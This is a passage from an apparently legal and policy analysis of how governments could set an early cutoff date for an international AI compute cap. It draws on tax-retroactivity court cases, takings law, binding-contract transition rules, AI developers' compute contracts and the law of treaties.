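However, doubt about adoption does less harm to a cutoff than to a tax. Kennedy wanted Americans to stop buying foreign securities, so he needed them to believe that the tax would pass. A cutoff only needs to remove the extra reward for training early. If developers think a cap is unlikely (a low *q* in the earlier inequality), they also expect to gain little from an exemption, so they have less reason to hurry. The danger of a rush is greatest when developers expect a cap but don't believe the cutoff date will hold.

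Treaty drafters usually could not supply a precise text at the start. The number in a compute cap is likely to be one of the most disputed parts of the negotiation, and the text may not be final until adoption. The sponsors could publish a full draft with their first announcement, as the British protocol expects ministers to do, and accept a later cutoff for any model covered only because negotiators tightened the terms.

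Surprise would be the hardest part to arrange. A finance ministry can write a bill in secret because it needs few people's help, and two governments might be able to keep a short joint statement on AI secret, but forty governments could not. The only cutoff date that could surprise AI developers is therefore the date of the first announcement, and if that announcement doesn't name a cutoff, governments cannot choose that date later.

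### Criticism of "legislation by press release"

Critics call this practice "legislation by press release". The main objection is constitutional, because if people must change their plans as soon as a minister speaks, the minister has in effect made law without parliament. REB's *Retrospective CGT bill derided* reports that an Australian parliamentary committee, commenting on a capital gains tax bill, said that expecting people to follow ministers' announcements rather than the law tends to undermine the principle that parliament makes the law.

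The Pattullos made the same argument about the Interest Equalization Tax, pointing out that it had partly achieved its purpose before Congress voted because so many people had heeded the warnings. Laramore accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion, reasoning that there was no tax until Congress passed one and that the warnings made the early date fair.

The Australian Taxation Office's guidance *New legislation* (2025) explains that the office has no authority to collect a new or higher tax until parliament enacts it. Taxpayers can follow the existing law in the meantime, but if the change passes they must correct their returns and pay the difference, so the office suggests they consider setting money aside. It also tells people if they need to do something new before the law passes. Governments announcing a compute cap could likewise ask developers to preserve the training records that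 inspectors would need from that day on.

The constitutional objection is harder to answer for a treaty. The reply in tax cases depends on a legislature that will soon vote on the bill and can change its date, as Australia's Senate does when ministers are slow. Parliaments usually have to approve or reject a treaty as a whole after governments have negotiated it, and by then developers may have spent years obeying the announcement. Each government could reduce the problem by asking its parliament to endorse the cutoff date when talks begin.

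Other critics worry more about uncertainty. Bizcommunity's *Tax legislation by 'press release' undermines investors' confidence* (2017), written by a tax lawyer in Johannesburg, describes how South Africa's finance minister raised the tax on dividends from 15 to 20 percent on the day of his budget speech. Taxpayers in this position don't know whether the legislature will pass a change or in what form. South Africa's Treasury defends early dates as a way to close loopholes and prevent an "announcement effect", in which people act to avoid a change as soon as they hear about it.

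The article's evidence of economic damage is weaker. According to the article, India fell from 131st to 134th in a World Bank index of investment friendliness after changing its tax law retroactively in a dispute with Vodafone. Three places is a small drop, and many other things affect the ranking. India had also changed the law for a deal that was already complete, which is much worse for investors than applying a tax from the date of a public warning.

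In one respect, the tax comparison makes an early cutoff look harsher than it is. An announcement-date tax charges people for something they did before the law existed. Gribnau and Pauwels distinguish this from a law that applies only going forward but makes no exception for existing situations. A ban on keeping above-cap models that does not punish past training would be the second, milder kind.

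A government that abandons a tax can refund anyone who paid it, but it cannot fully compensate a developer that gave up a large training run because of a treaty that never came into force. Money might cover the cost of the idle chips, but by then the developer's rivals could be a year ahead.

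## When do courts let a law reach back to its announcement?

Governments would enforce a compute cap through national laws, so a developer that lost a model to an early cutoff could challenge the cutoff in court. The closest precedents are about taxes. American, German and EU judges have accepted some taxes that applied before the legislature passed them, usually by less than a year. Belgian judges rejected one where the gap was only four months. Courts are much stricter about retroactive criminal penalties. A ban on using something a company already owns may also entitle the company to compensation.

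### An estate tax loophole in the United States

In October 1986 Congress created a tax break to encourage owners to sell their companies to their employees. An estate could deduct half the proceeds from selling a company's shares to that company's employee stock ownership plan, a fund that holds shares for employees. Congress did not require the person who died to have owned the shares.

Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, used this deduction. On 10 December 1986 he spent $11.2 million of the estate's money on shares in MCI, a telephone company. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan at a loss of $631,000. The deduction cut the estate's tax by $2.5 million, so the estate ended up about $1.9 million better off.

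On 5 January 1987 the IRS announced that it would allow the deduction only for shares the deceased had owned. Congress passed that rule in December 1987 and applied it as if it had been in the original law. Carlton lost his deduction and sued.

All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against Carlton in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). The majority found that Congress had a legitimate purpose, since it had expected the tax break to cost $300 million over five years and then learned that it might cost $7 billion. Congress had also acted promptly and made the change retroactive for only a modest period, slightly more than a year by the Congressional Research Service's count. The majority reasoned that "tax legislation is not a promise", so Carlton's reliance on the law as written was not enough for him to win.

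Carlton sold the shares more than three weeks before the IRS announcement, so he had no warning. The court of appeals had thought the lack of warning important, but the Supreme Court held that it did not decide the case. A developer that trained a model after a public warning would have a weaker complaint than Carlton did.

Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but suggested a limit. She wrote that going back further than the year before the legislative session that passed the law would raise serious constitutional questions. She noted that the court had accepted a longer period for a state tax passed in 1935 on income from 1933. That legislature met only every two years and had acted at its first opportunity. According to *Retroactive Tax Legislation*, a law review article, several state courts have since relied on her opinion to strike down laws.

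Justice Scalia thought the majority's test would allow every retroactive tax, because raising revenue is always a legitimate purpose. He found Carlton's treatment harsh, since Congress had invited people to spend money and then made the spending worthless. He still voted against Carlton, because he believed the due process clause guarantees only fair procedures. A developer that trains a model after an announced cutoff could not complain that it had been invited to spend money, because governments would have told it not to expect an exemption.

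### A Dutch press release

Goed Wonen, a Dutch housing association, had built homes to rent out. Rent was exempt from VAT, so landlords generally could not reclaim the VAT paid on construction. On 28 April 1995 the association set up a foundation and sold it the right to use three housing complexes for ten years, at less than cost. Because that sale was taxable, the association could reclaim this VAT, and it was refunded about 640,000 guilders.

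Four weeks earlier, on 31 March, the Dutch government had announced in a press release that it would close this loophole from 6 p.m. that day. The bill reached parliament on 23 May and came into force on 29 December. The tax inspector then demanded the refund back.

The association's successor argued that nobody could be expected to read every press release or assume that every announced plan would become law. It called the release brief and vague, and pointed out that the full text appeared only on 23 May. It also said the government had known about such schemes for years, so backdating the law was unnecessary.

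In *Goed Wonen* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled that a country may exceptionally backdate a VAT law to prevent large-scale avoidance while parliament considers it. This is allowed only if the government warned the people affected about the change and its starting date, clearly enough for them to understand the consequences for their own transactions. The court left the Dutch courts to decide whether the warning was clear enough and whether the risk of a rush to avoid the tax was serious enough.

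The judges answered the argument about old schemes by accepting that the government had backdated the law because it feared a rush between the decision and the law's start, not to end schemes people had used for years. An announcement-date cutoff for AI models under a compute cap would have the same justification.

### Thirteen days in Germany

In 2001 Germany extended its trade tax, a tax on business profits, to dividends that businesses received from small shareholdings. The rule first appeared on 11 December, when the committee that mediates between the two chambers of parliament proposed adding it to the government's bill. Both chambers accepted it within nine days, and it became law on 24 December, but it applied to the whole of 2001.

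The Federal Constitutional Court held the tax valid for dividends that accrued after 11 December and invalid for those that accrued earlier that year, as it explained in *Protection of Legitimate Expectations of the Continued Application of a Fiscal Law* (2012).

The judges considered how likely the announced change was to become law. Once someone introduces a bill in parliament, taxpayers can no longer fully rely on the old rules. A mediation proposal is a stronger warning, because it comes at the end of the process and parliament usually accepts it. The judges also considered how important the money was to its owner. In a 2010 case about severance pay, the court had protected payments that employees received before the new law's publication. PwC's *Retrospective application of tax changes* notes that in both cases the court did not allow the new tax to cover specific transactions from before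 any authoritative announcement.

A later ruling, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaint against trade tax liability on profits* (2018), upheld a tax even though parliament had changed the bill's text after publication. The partners in a brewing company approved the sale of their shares on 1 September 2001, two weeks after the government had sent parliament a bill to tax such sales. The profits came to about €663 million and the tax to almost €107 million. Parliament changed the wording of the exemption, then suspended the new rule by mistake and had to pass it again in July 2002. The court reasoned that the published bill had made its aim clear.

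This would help governments that adjusted the wording of a treaty after publishing a draft. It would help less if they lowered the cap, since developers whose models fell between the old and new caps would have had no warning from the first draft.

### Two refusals in Belgium

On 27 October 2022, Belgium's Constitutional Court rejected two early starting dates. The first was in a law that came into force on 21 August 2016 but raised a tax on banks from 1 January of that year. The government wanted to replace several bank taxes with one and raise €805 million a year. In *Entscheid Nr. 136/2022* (2022), the court held that a law may apply retroactively only if this is indispensable to a public aim, and found that nobody had explained why these aims required it.

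The second case is closer to an AI cutoff. On 30 October 2020 the Belgian media widely reported a government plan to tax investment accounts worth more than €1 million at 0.15 percent a year. On 4 November the government published a notice in the official journal that gave the threshold and rate and listed forbidden ways of avoiding the tax, such as splitting one account into two. The law came into force on 26 February 2021, but its general rule against avoidance applied from 30 October 2020.

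The Belgian Constitutional Court (2022) upheld the tax but annulled the early date. It held that fear of large-scale avoidance was not enough on its own to justify that date. The official notice made the change more predictable, but it had no legal force and so could not remove the uncertainty. The early date was even harder to justify because it came five days before the notice.

The judges also noticed that the government had contradicted itself. It defended the early date by saying people could easily avoid the tax, but it had defended the €1 million threshold by saying many large investors would struggle to find realistic alternatives. A government could contradict itself in the same way over AI if it assured parliament that no company could train an above-cap model in time, then told a court it had needed an early cutoff to prevent a rush.

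### The common test

| Case | Early date the court examined | Time until the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carlton* | Start of the original tax break | 14 months | Upheld |
| *Goed Wonen* | Press release | 9 months | Allowed if Dutch courts were satisfied about the risk and the notice |
| German tax on dividends | Mediation proposal | 13 days | Upheld from that date but not before |
| German tax on share sales | Bill sent to parliament | 11 months | Upheld |
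| Belgian bank tax | Start of the tax year | Almost 8 months | Struck down |
| Belgian tax on investment accounts | Media reports | 4 months | Struck down |

Courts are most likely to uphold a backdated tax if the government gave clear notice, faced a real risk of avoidance, passed the law soon afterwards and had a public purpose that required the early date. They disagree about how much each condition matters. The American judges did not require notice, while the Belgian judges thought even an official notice was not enough.

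### A developer that trained after the announcement

Suppose the treaty in the invented timetable uses an announcement-date cutoff. The developer of Model E finished it in June 2029. In February 2031, the developer loses the right to run it and sues.

The government could argue that it had published both the cap and the cutoff more than two years before the developer finished, and that a later cutoff would have encouraged the training it wanted to prevent. It could also deny that the law is retroactive. Under the Belgian court's definition, a tax rule is retroactive only if it applies to situations that were already complete when it came into force, and running a model in 2031 is not such a situation. German judges would probably treat the ban as "quasi-retroactive", meaning that it attaches future consequences to past events, which they generally allow if the burden is proportionate. In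 the United States, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to give economic rights only weak protection, upholding any rule that is rationally related to a conceivable legitimate purpose.

The developer's best argument is that the 43 months between the announcement and the treaty's entry into force are about three times the longest gap in the table. The developer could add that the announcement had no legal force and that the treaty might have failed. Under the German court's reasoning, this argument is weak for Model E, because governments had adopted the text a year before the developer finished the model. It is much stronger for Model B, which its developer finished in June 2027, before talks opened. If the first announcement was only a short statement of intent, a German court might well protect Model B.

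Governments could largely remove this objection if their parliaments endorsed the cutoff date in a short national law soon after the announcement, and left the ban itself until the treaty was ready. Developers would then be uncertain about the date for months instead of years, and the warning would have legal force.

The developer might also complain of unequal treatment, because a competitor that finished an identical model in January 2027 could keep it. Mark and Scher discuss a case in which an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in return for connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue because the difference seemed irrational. A cutoff date has an obvious reason, so the developer would probably lose this argument.

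The government would find it harder to dismiss a dispute about the facts. Suppose the developer of Model B says it finished in February 2027 and only fixed bugs after that. According to Mark and Scher, American law requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away a protected interest. In *Bell v. Burson*, the Supreme Court rejected a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without a prior hearing on whether they might be liable. A developer should likewise have a chance to prove its finishing date before it has to shut the model down.

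### Where the tax cases stop

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers criminal laws but not civil ones. Congress may not make an act a crime after someone has done it, or increase the punishment afterwards. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same two prohibitions, with a narrow exception for acts that were already criminal under generally recognised principles of law.

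A government cannot avoid these rules by making an announcement, however clear. It can therefore punish the developer of Model E for running it after the ban starts, but not for having trained it. Calling the penalty a civil fine might not avoid the rules either, because the European Court of Human Rights also considers the penalty's severity and purpose.

A ban on possession can avoid this problem, as the American rules on bump stocks show. These devices let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. From 26 March 2019, owners who had not destroyed or surrendered their bump stocks faced criminal penalties, according to *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The penalties were for keeping the devices after that date, not for having bought them.

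### Does the government have to pay?

Bump-stock owners also demanded compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Federalist Society notes that this protection covers personal property as well as land. In *McCutchen*, a federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021), the court reasoned that the owners needed an established right to keep the devices, and that federal machine-gun law already limited their ownership.

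In 2024, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks were not machine guns under that law. In May 2025 the Court of Federal Claims held that owners who had destroyed their devices on government orders had properly alleged a taking, as the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation (2025) reports. The ruling let their case proceed but did not decide whether the government owed them money.

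An AI developer would first have to show that its model is property. Developers usually cannot copyright weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, so they rely on trade secret law (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as private property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

The developer could then argue that a ban on running the model destroys all of its economic value, which can automatically count as a taking. But judges disagree about whether this rule applies to property other than land. The developer might also still earn something by using the model's methods and data in smaller, legal models.

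If the automatic rule does not apply, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner's expectations for the investment were reasonable, and how the government interfered. An early announcement matters most to the owner's expectations. In *Monsanto*, a company that had submitted secret pesticide data to a regulator had a claim only for the years in which the law promised to keep the data secret. A developer that invested after governments had said they would grant no exemption could hardly claim to have relied on one. A developer that finished its model before the announcement would have a much better claim, but an announcement-date cutoff would let it keep the model anyway.

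Musser mentions that in an emergency governments may sometimes take property without paying for it, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. A government might try to extend these exceptions to dangerous models. That would be easier for a model that helps people build weapons than for one that merely exceeds the cap.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk in advance. Mark and Scher advise them to state when a developer's legal entitlement to a model begins and to use licences that expire. A national law passed soon after the announcement could bar anyone from acquiring a lasting right to run an above-cap model finished after the cutoff. Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. A court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco-ingredient disclosure law that had no such procedure, whereas in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a law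 that sent disputes to arbitration first. With such a procedure, a government that lost would probably have to pay the developer but could keep the ban.

### China

Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, supervises whether those laws follow the constitution. Under China's Legislation Law, laws are not retroactive unless a special provision makes them so to better protect the rights and interests of people or organisations. An early cutoff would not fit that exception, but a ban on running models from a future date would probably not need it. A Chinese developer could sue an agency for applying the cutoff wrongly, for example by misdating the developer's model, but could not ask a court to annul the cutoff itself.

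## What do binding-contract rules protect, and what would they protect in AI?

Lawmakers who choose an early cutoff often include a binding-contract rule, which exempts transactions that were already fixed by an enforceable contract on a stated date. A company that has signed a contract to buy a machine may have to complete the purchase whatever happens to its taxes, so an early cutoff cannot discourage it from signing. According to Leblang and colleagues, Congress generally grants this exemption even when it backdates a rule against tax avoidance. The rule aimed at Seagram and DuPont, for example, exempted payouts under contracts that were binding on 3 May 1995, the day the bill appeared.

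AI companies would probably ask for the same treatment, since they have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. But a contract for computing power doesn't commit a company to train a model above the cap.

### The end of the investment tax credit

Until the mid-1980s, an American company that bought new equipment could subtract up to 10 percent of the price from its tax bill. Congress abolished this credit in the Tax Reform Act of 1986. According to the Federal Circuit in *B.F. Goodrich Company v. the United States*, Congress had decided that the credit drew too much investment into the industries it favoured. President Reagan signed the act on 22 October 1986, but the credit ended for equipment put into use after 31 December 1985. The House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill two weeks before that cutoff, so companies that ordered equipment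 in 1986 knew they might not get the credit.

Companies that had committed to an investment by the end of 1985 could still claim the investment credit. The IRS's *Investment Credit Transition Rule* (2000), which is internal legal advice, sets out three ways to qualify. A company could have a written contract for the equipment that was binding on 31 December 1985. If it was building the equipment itself, it had to have started by then and have spent or committed the lesser of $1 million or 5 percent of the cost. For a whole factory, it needed a written plan and had to have started construction and spent or committed more than half the cost.

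Even then, the company had to put the equipment into use by a deadline that depended on how long such equipment normally lasted. Equipment with an expected life of five or six years, such as computers, had to be in use by the end of 1986, while the longest-lived equipment had until the end of 1990. A substantial change to the contract after 1985 ended the protection, so a company couldn't enlarge an old contract.

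The IRS advice concerned a company that had asked for proposals for a new system and whose preferred supplier amended its offer eleven times. In 1985 the company's board approved the money, and an executive wrote to a colleague, "You have a deal". The company congratulated the supplier on its selection but told it that technical staff would be in touch to settle the specifications and contract wording. They signed a formal contract only in 1986. The company also couldn't find the proposal it claimed to have accepted. The IRS concluded that the company had no written, binding contract at the end of 1985 and refused the credit. By the same standard, an AI company that had only announced a partnership with a chip maker would get no exemption.

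### What makes a contract binding

Treasury Regulation 1.168(k)-2, which covers how quickly companies can deduct the cost of equipment, contains a modern version of the 1986 test. A contract is binding if the other side can enforce it against the buyer under state law and it does not limit damages to less than 5 percent of the total price. So if a company orders $100 million of chips and can cancel for $4 million, the order is not binding, but if cancelling costs $5 million, it is.

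Under the regulation, a contract can be binding even if it depends on a condition that neither side controls, such as a city's approval of a building. If one side controls the condition, the contract counts as binding only from the day that side meets it. A contract that the buyer can cancel without penalty for a month counts as binding from the end of that month.

A letter of intent is not a binding contract, and neither is an option to buy, because the holder can decide not to use it. A supply agreement counts only once it specifies both the quantity and the design. In one of the regulation's examples, a company agrees to buy 20 lamps without saying which model. That agreement isn't binding, but the company's later order for 20 lamps of a named model is.

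For equipment that a company builds for itself, the test is when significant physical work begins. For a petrol station, digging the foundations counts, but clearing the site, planning, financing and research don't. A company may instead use the date on which it has spent more than 10 percent of the cost, excluding land and preliminary work. For a film, the date is the first day of principal photography.

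These self-building rules matter for AI because developers usually train their own models. The nearest equivalent of physical work is probably the first step of the main training run. If so, design work and small experiments would not count, but a run half finished at the cutoff would, which is another hard case for drafters.

### When buyers would rather not be bound

Congress has also used contract dates to exclude earlier purchases from a new tax break. In December 2017 it let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, but only if they acquired it after 27 September, the day Republican leaders published their tax plan. If a company had signed a binding contract by that day, the equipment did not qualify, even if it arrived months later.

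The deduction later shrank, and in July 2025 Congress restored it in full for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump's second inauguration. The IRS (2026) has told companies to apply the 2017 contract rules with the new date. Suppose two companies each received a $10 million machine in June 2025. The one that signed its contract on 10 January could generally deduct $4 million in the first year, while the one that signed on 10 February could deduct all $10 million.

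In 1986, companies wanted to show that their contracts were binding, but after 2017 many wanted to show that they were not. In Tax Notes' *Aviation Group Seeks Clarity in Depreciation Deduction Regs*, for example, the group wanted the damages test to consider only what the buyer would owe, so that a buyer who could leave the contract for less than 5 percent of the price would not be bound. According to another comment letter published by Tax Notes, a buyer with a cancellable contract could still drop the purchase in light of the new tax break.

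An AI company might want to persuade a regulator that its contracts are firm commitments that deserve an exemption, while also assuring investors that it could put the same chips to other uses if governments adopted a cap. Regulators could compare the two accounts, since publicly traded companies have to describe their large contracts.

### Lobbying and token construction

Some companies found the general rules of 1986 too restrictive and lobbied Congress for their own exemptions. The final act contained hundreds of these, and lawmakers often wrote them to fit one company without naming it. One provision covered Phillips Petroleum by describing a corporation founded on 13 June 1917 with its main office in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. Donald Barlett and James Steele of the *Philadelphia Inquirer* won a Pulitzer Prize for tracing who had benefited from these exemptions.

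The transition rules also led to years of litigation. Alito (2000) wrote the appeals court's opinion in a case where Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, sought a $77 million refund under one of them. In *FPL Group, Inc. v. Comm'r*, an electricity company was still claiming almost $29 million of credits in 2005 for equipment it had put into use between 1988 and 1990. A treaty would face more of these disputes than a tax law does, because each state whose ratification it needed could demand an exemption for its own developers.

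A more recent change shows how governments try to stop companies from qualifying with token commitments. In July 2025 Congress ended tax credits for wind and solar projects that come into use after 2027, unless their builders start construction by 4 July 2026. Under earlier guidance, builders could show they had started by doing significant physical work or by spending 5 percent of the project's cost. They could meet the spending test by buying some equipment and storing it in a warehouse.

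Three days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". The IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (Notice 2025-42, 2025) removed the 5 percent test for most wind and solar projects. Builders now have to do physical work, such as digging a turbine's foundations. Factory work on components counts if a binding contract already covers it, unless the manufacturer normally keeps those components in stock.

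The IRS set no minimum amount of work, so a builder could still start with very little. It therefore also requires construction to be continuous. It assumes this requirement is met if the project is in use by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction started. Otherwise it looks at the facts and excuses some delays, including those due to bad weather, late permits and shortages.

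According to Husch Blackwell's *Treasury Guidance Tightens "Beginning of Construction" Standards for Clean Energy Tax Credits*, the IRS issued the notice on 15 August but applied the stricter test only to projects that had not begun under the old tests before 2 September. Builders therefore still had 18 days to qualify by spending money.

Both of the old tests would be easy to exploit in AI. A developer could spend 5 percent of the cost of a training run on chips it wanted anyway, or train a huge model for one day and then pause for two years. Drafters could require continuous training and set a final deadline, but they should be wary of excusing delays caused by shortages. AI chips have been scarce for years, so nearly any developer could use that excuse.

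### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic's contracts are a good test of how the American definition would work, because the company had to describe them when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The table uses figures from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September 2026 Reuters story published by KSL.

| Supplier | Planned spending | Terms |
|---|---|---|
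| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion by April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Largely non-cancellable |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion by 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |

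A firm order for a stated number of a particular chip would clearly be binding. So would most of the Broadcom leases, if they specify the equipment. A general agreement with a chip maker to buy future products would not count until the developer placed orders under it.

The cloud contracts are harder to classify. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their services, which makes the debt binding. But if a contract fixes only the amount to be spent and lets the customer choose services later, it resembles the agreement to buy lamps without specifying a model.

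The SpaceX contract shows how clever drafting could defeat the 5 percent test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the original version, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Payments over the notice period come to $3.75 billion, or about 8 percent of the total price. A lawyer could argue that this is a cancellation charge above 5 percent and that the whole contract is therefore binding, although a regulator would naturally say that Anthropic is committed to only about three months. A treaty could avoid the argument by protecting only the part of a contract that the developer can no longer cancel.

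Data-centre leases are usually firm and can last for decades. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. The owner, TeraWulf, is to deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028. In the invented timetable, such a lease would begin around the announcement and still have more than 15 years to run when the ban began to apply.

But none of these contracts obliges a developer to train one very large model. SpaceX describes what it provides as "access to compute capacity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic uses such capacity to train models and to run them for customers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has also spent years on software that decides which jobs to run on which chips and in whose data centres.

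At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run, the developer could use the same 11 days for ten training runs or to answer customers' questions. The cap might make the cluster less profitable, but it would not stop the developer from using it or paying for it.

The machine in the 1986 rules was different because the contract was for the thing whose tax treatment had changed. Similarly, under the depreciation regulation, a binding contract for a component does not count as a binding contract for the larger thing the buyer means to build with it. If drafters followed that principle, a chip order made before the cutoff would protect the purchase of the chips but not the model.

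### Promises to deliver a model

A developer might instead have promised a customer a particular model. This is closer to the usual case for relief, and a rule in the 1986 act could serve as a precedent. Companies could keep the credit for equipment that was clearly linked to a written contract to supply goods or services and was needed to fulfil it. Torruella, an appeal judge, considered whether equipment bought by Commonwealth Energy System qualified under this rule.

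Most contracts between AI companies and their customers would probably fail such a test. A bank that pays for access to a chatbot typically gets whichever models the developer offers, and rarely cares how much computation went into them. Even if the developer had promised a certain level of performance, it might reach that level under the cap with better algorithms, so the above-cap run would not be necessary.

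A contract that required a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be a stronger case for protection, but it would be easy to fake, because a developer could sign one with its own subsidiary or a friendly investor. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and customers, so even a rule against contracts between related companies would need careful wording. A sensible rule might protect only contracts that an independent customer signed before the announcement and that state the amount of training compute.

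Such a developer may not need an exemption to avoid being sued. American contract law generally excuses people from a promise that a new law forbids them to keep, unless they accepted that risk. The developer would lose the sale but would not usually owe damages for failing to deliver. The same principle would do little to excuse it from paying its cloud bills, since it could still legally use the chips for smaller models.

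### How much a broad exemption could cover

A prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion. In early November the company reported $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with half due before the end of 2030 and payments continuing until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

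Some of Anthropic's AI commitments would not pass a binding-contract test. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining amount, about $682 billion, is mostly for computing.

Suppose a treaty exempted any training run on chips that a developer had contracted for before the cutoff. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the computation for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $54 million. One percent of the $682 billion would pay for more than 120 such runs. The cap would have almost no effect on Anthropic, and the exemption could last until 2045. Smaller companies without long contracts would have to obey the cap immediately.

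A broad exemption would also bring back the rush that an early cutoff is supposed to prevent. If developers expected an announcement, they could hurry to sign contracts, which takes much less time than training a model and might cost far less. In the earlier example, hurrying cost $1 billion, and an exempt model finished just before the ban brought in about $7.7 billion. Now suppose the developer signs a $1 billion contract that it can cancel for 5 percent, or $50 million. It goes ahead only if governments adopt the cap and exempt the contract, in which case it gains about $6.7 billion. If the chance of adoption is 30 percent, signing is worthwhile if the developer sees even a 2.5 percent chance that governments would exempt the contract, compared with 43 percent when it had to train the model first.

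### Narrower kinds of relief

Governments could let developers use the chips they had contracted for, but only to train models below the cap and to run models that the treaty allows. Developers would not need this permission under a treaty that limited only the size of training runs, but it would matter under a stricter one, such as a treaty with the limits on processing speed in *A Narrow Path*. A developer leasing a cluster above that limit could keep the lease if it divided the cluster into smaller parts and let inspectors check that the parts weren't working together.

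A developer that still lost money could receive compensation, which Kaplow prefers to an exemption because it does not let the harmful activity continue. The compensation formula could follow the contract in the IRS advice, which let the buyer cancel at any time. If the two sides couldn't agree on a fair sum, the buyer would pay the supplier's costs, including the costs of settling with subcontractors, plus up to 20 percent for overheads. The total could not exceed the contract price and included nothing for the supplier's expected profits. A treaty fund could similarly cover a developer's unavoidable costs under old contracts, minus whatever the developer could earn by using the chips lawfully or renting them out.

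Those earnings might be large. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. Such a company could probably keep much of its capacity busy with customers, especially if the cap also held back its competitors. But demand might fall if models improved more slowly, and then the claims could be very large. Lenders would also have a stake. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt. Governments would have to limit compensation to contracts signed before the announcement, or developers would sign larger ones knowing that taxpayers would share the losses.

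If negotiators had to exempt some training to reach a deal, they could limit it, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did for factories already under contract. For example, a developer with a qualifying contract could train one model with up to three times the treaty's computation cap, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, rivals that stayed within the cap would take about seven months to match a model trained at that limit, compared with 15 months for one trained at ten times the cap. If research restrictions slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, matching the smaller model would take nearly three years.

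The ceiling would have to apply to each developer's total exempt training as well as to each model. Otherwise a company with twenty contracts could claim twenty exemptions, or combine several exempt runs into one much larger model.

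## Can a treaty set a cutoff earlier than its entry into force?

A treaty can set an earlier cutoff if the states that join it agree to one in the text. Without such a date, a treaty normally governs only what happens after it binds a state. Governments have agreed to earlier dates for warships, nuclear weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agreed date binds the states that join, but companies may still have rights under other treaties, and countries that refuse to join are not bound by it.

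### What the law of treaties allows

Under the general rule in Article 28 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty does not bind a state in relation to an act or fact from before it entered into force for that state, or to a situation that had ended by then, "unless a different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established".

A ban on keeping above-cap models would hardly conflict with Article 28's rule against retroactivity, because keeping a model is a continuing situation even though training it is a past act. Drafters would need the article's exception only for a harsher measure, such as requiring states to confiscate what developers had earned from above-cap models before the treaty. They should still write the cutoff as a calendar date, because a state trying to prove an unwritten intention would have to rely on old negotiating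 records.

Article 18 requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it would do little to stop front-running of an AI cap. It applies only from signature, October 2028 in the invented timetable, which is too late for Models B, C and D. Whether it forbids Model E, finished eight months after signature, depends on the cutoff. If the treaty exempts every model finished before entry into force, a state can argue that the text permits Model E. If the cutoff is the announcement date, the developer will have to give Model E up anyway, so training it hardly defeats the treaty. A state would breach Article 18 more clearly by doing something no later ban could undo, such as publishing the weights of an above-cap model after signing.

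The duty also falls on states, while most developers are private companies, so a government that fails to stop a company could deny that it had acted. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States did this in May 2002, when it told the UN Secretary-General that it would not become a party to the treaty creating the International Criminal Court and so had no legal obligations from its signature. States that have ratified must respect the duty while they wait for others, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and the convention does not specify how long that is.

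Provisional application under Article 25 is stronger, because states follow specific rules instead of a vague duty. They could agree to apply the ban on above-cap training from signature, before the rest of the treaty takes effect. Such arrangements can last for decades. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, only provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

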